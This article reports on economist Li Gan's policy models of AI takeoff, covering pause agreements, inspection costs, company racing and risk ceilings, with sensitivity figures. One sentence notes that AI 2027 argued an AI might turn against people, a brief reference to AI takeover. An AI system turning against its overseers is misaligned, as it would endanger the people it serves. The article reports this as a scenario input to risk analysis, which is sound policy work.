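While forecasters argued about the length of takeoff, the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University included it in policy models. Three papers from November 2026 use figures from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August. In that example, getting from an automated coder to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% probability of catastrophe over that period. The leading country is four to eight months ahead of its rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan says these figures are judgements, not estimates, and uses them to illustrate how different policies would work.

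In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tests the kind of agreement that *AI 2040* describes, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up faster the later it started. It would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause but less than six after two years. As the pause goes on, the leader has less time to discover cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more inspection. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 inspection costs more than the agreement is worth, which is less than a third of the way through the five-year pause in *AI 2040*.

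Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks why competing companies go so fast. In the paper, three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to serve their joint interest, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 6%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership would close 91% of the gap between those two risks.

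Gan repeated both analyses with a takeoff twice as long.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Last month in which a joint pause still holds | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Risk of catastrophe if both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Risk after a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Risk if the leader pauses alone, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Share of the companies' risk gap closed by removing the contest | 91% | 92% |

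The longer takeoff barely moves the date on which the agreement fails, but it more than quadruples the risk that remains after a joint pause. The date barely moves partly because it depends mainly on how quickly the follower can catch up, and Gan kept the initial catch-up time at 12 months in both columns. The date is much more sensitive to the cost of inspections. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

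The 75% probability has a larger effect on both main results than the 18 months. The main example of the agreement uses milder risks that Gan chose for illustration. With the risks implied by the 75% figure, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't credible. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is no longer worth the cost of inspections. Among the competing companies, lowering the risk to 25% reduces the contest's share of the gap from 91% to 69%. AI 2027 argued only in words that the AI might turn against people, and its models didn't calculate the probability.

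Gan assumes that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, as the nine-month takeoff in AI 2027 does, no strength makes them choose half. Gan can still run the model for a nine-month takeoff by keeping the original strength, but the companies then put 95% of their computing power into research. Removing the contest in that case still closes 91% of the gap.

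One policy conclusion doesn't depend on any of these numbers. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. This follows from the structure of the model, however long takeoff lasts.

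The 18 months matter most directly in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which asks whether a government can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit the delay. Development may last at most 30 months, which is the 18-month takeoff plus the 12 months a rival would need to catch up. Safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to it. The government can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's central case assumes (17.2 ÷ 30).

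With a nine-month takeoff and everything else unchanged, the limit would be 21 months and the required productivity 82%. With a 36-month takeoff, the required productivity would be 36%. These figures are rough because Gan would also have to refit the danger to each length. But they show that a regulator relying on 18 months could make a promise it can't keep if takeoff is as fast as in AI 2027.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts cover a much wider range than Gan's tests. Gan reports that the project's forecasters gave median lengths of 9 to 18 months for this takeoff in October 2026, so the worked example used the top of that range. Each forecaster also gave a 10% chance to a much longer takeoff, with cutoffs ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan's "slow case" of 36 months is shorter than even the lowest cutoff.
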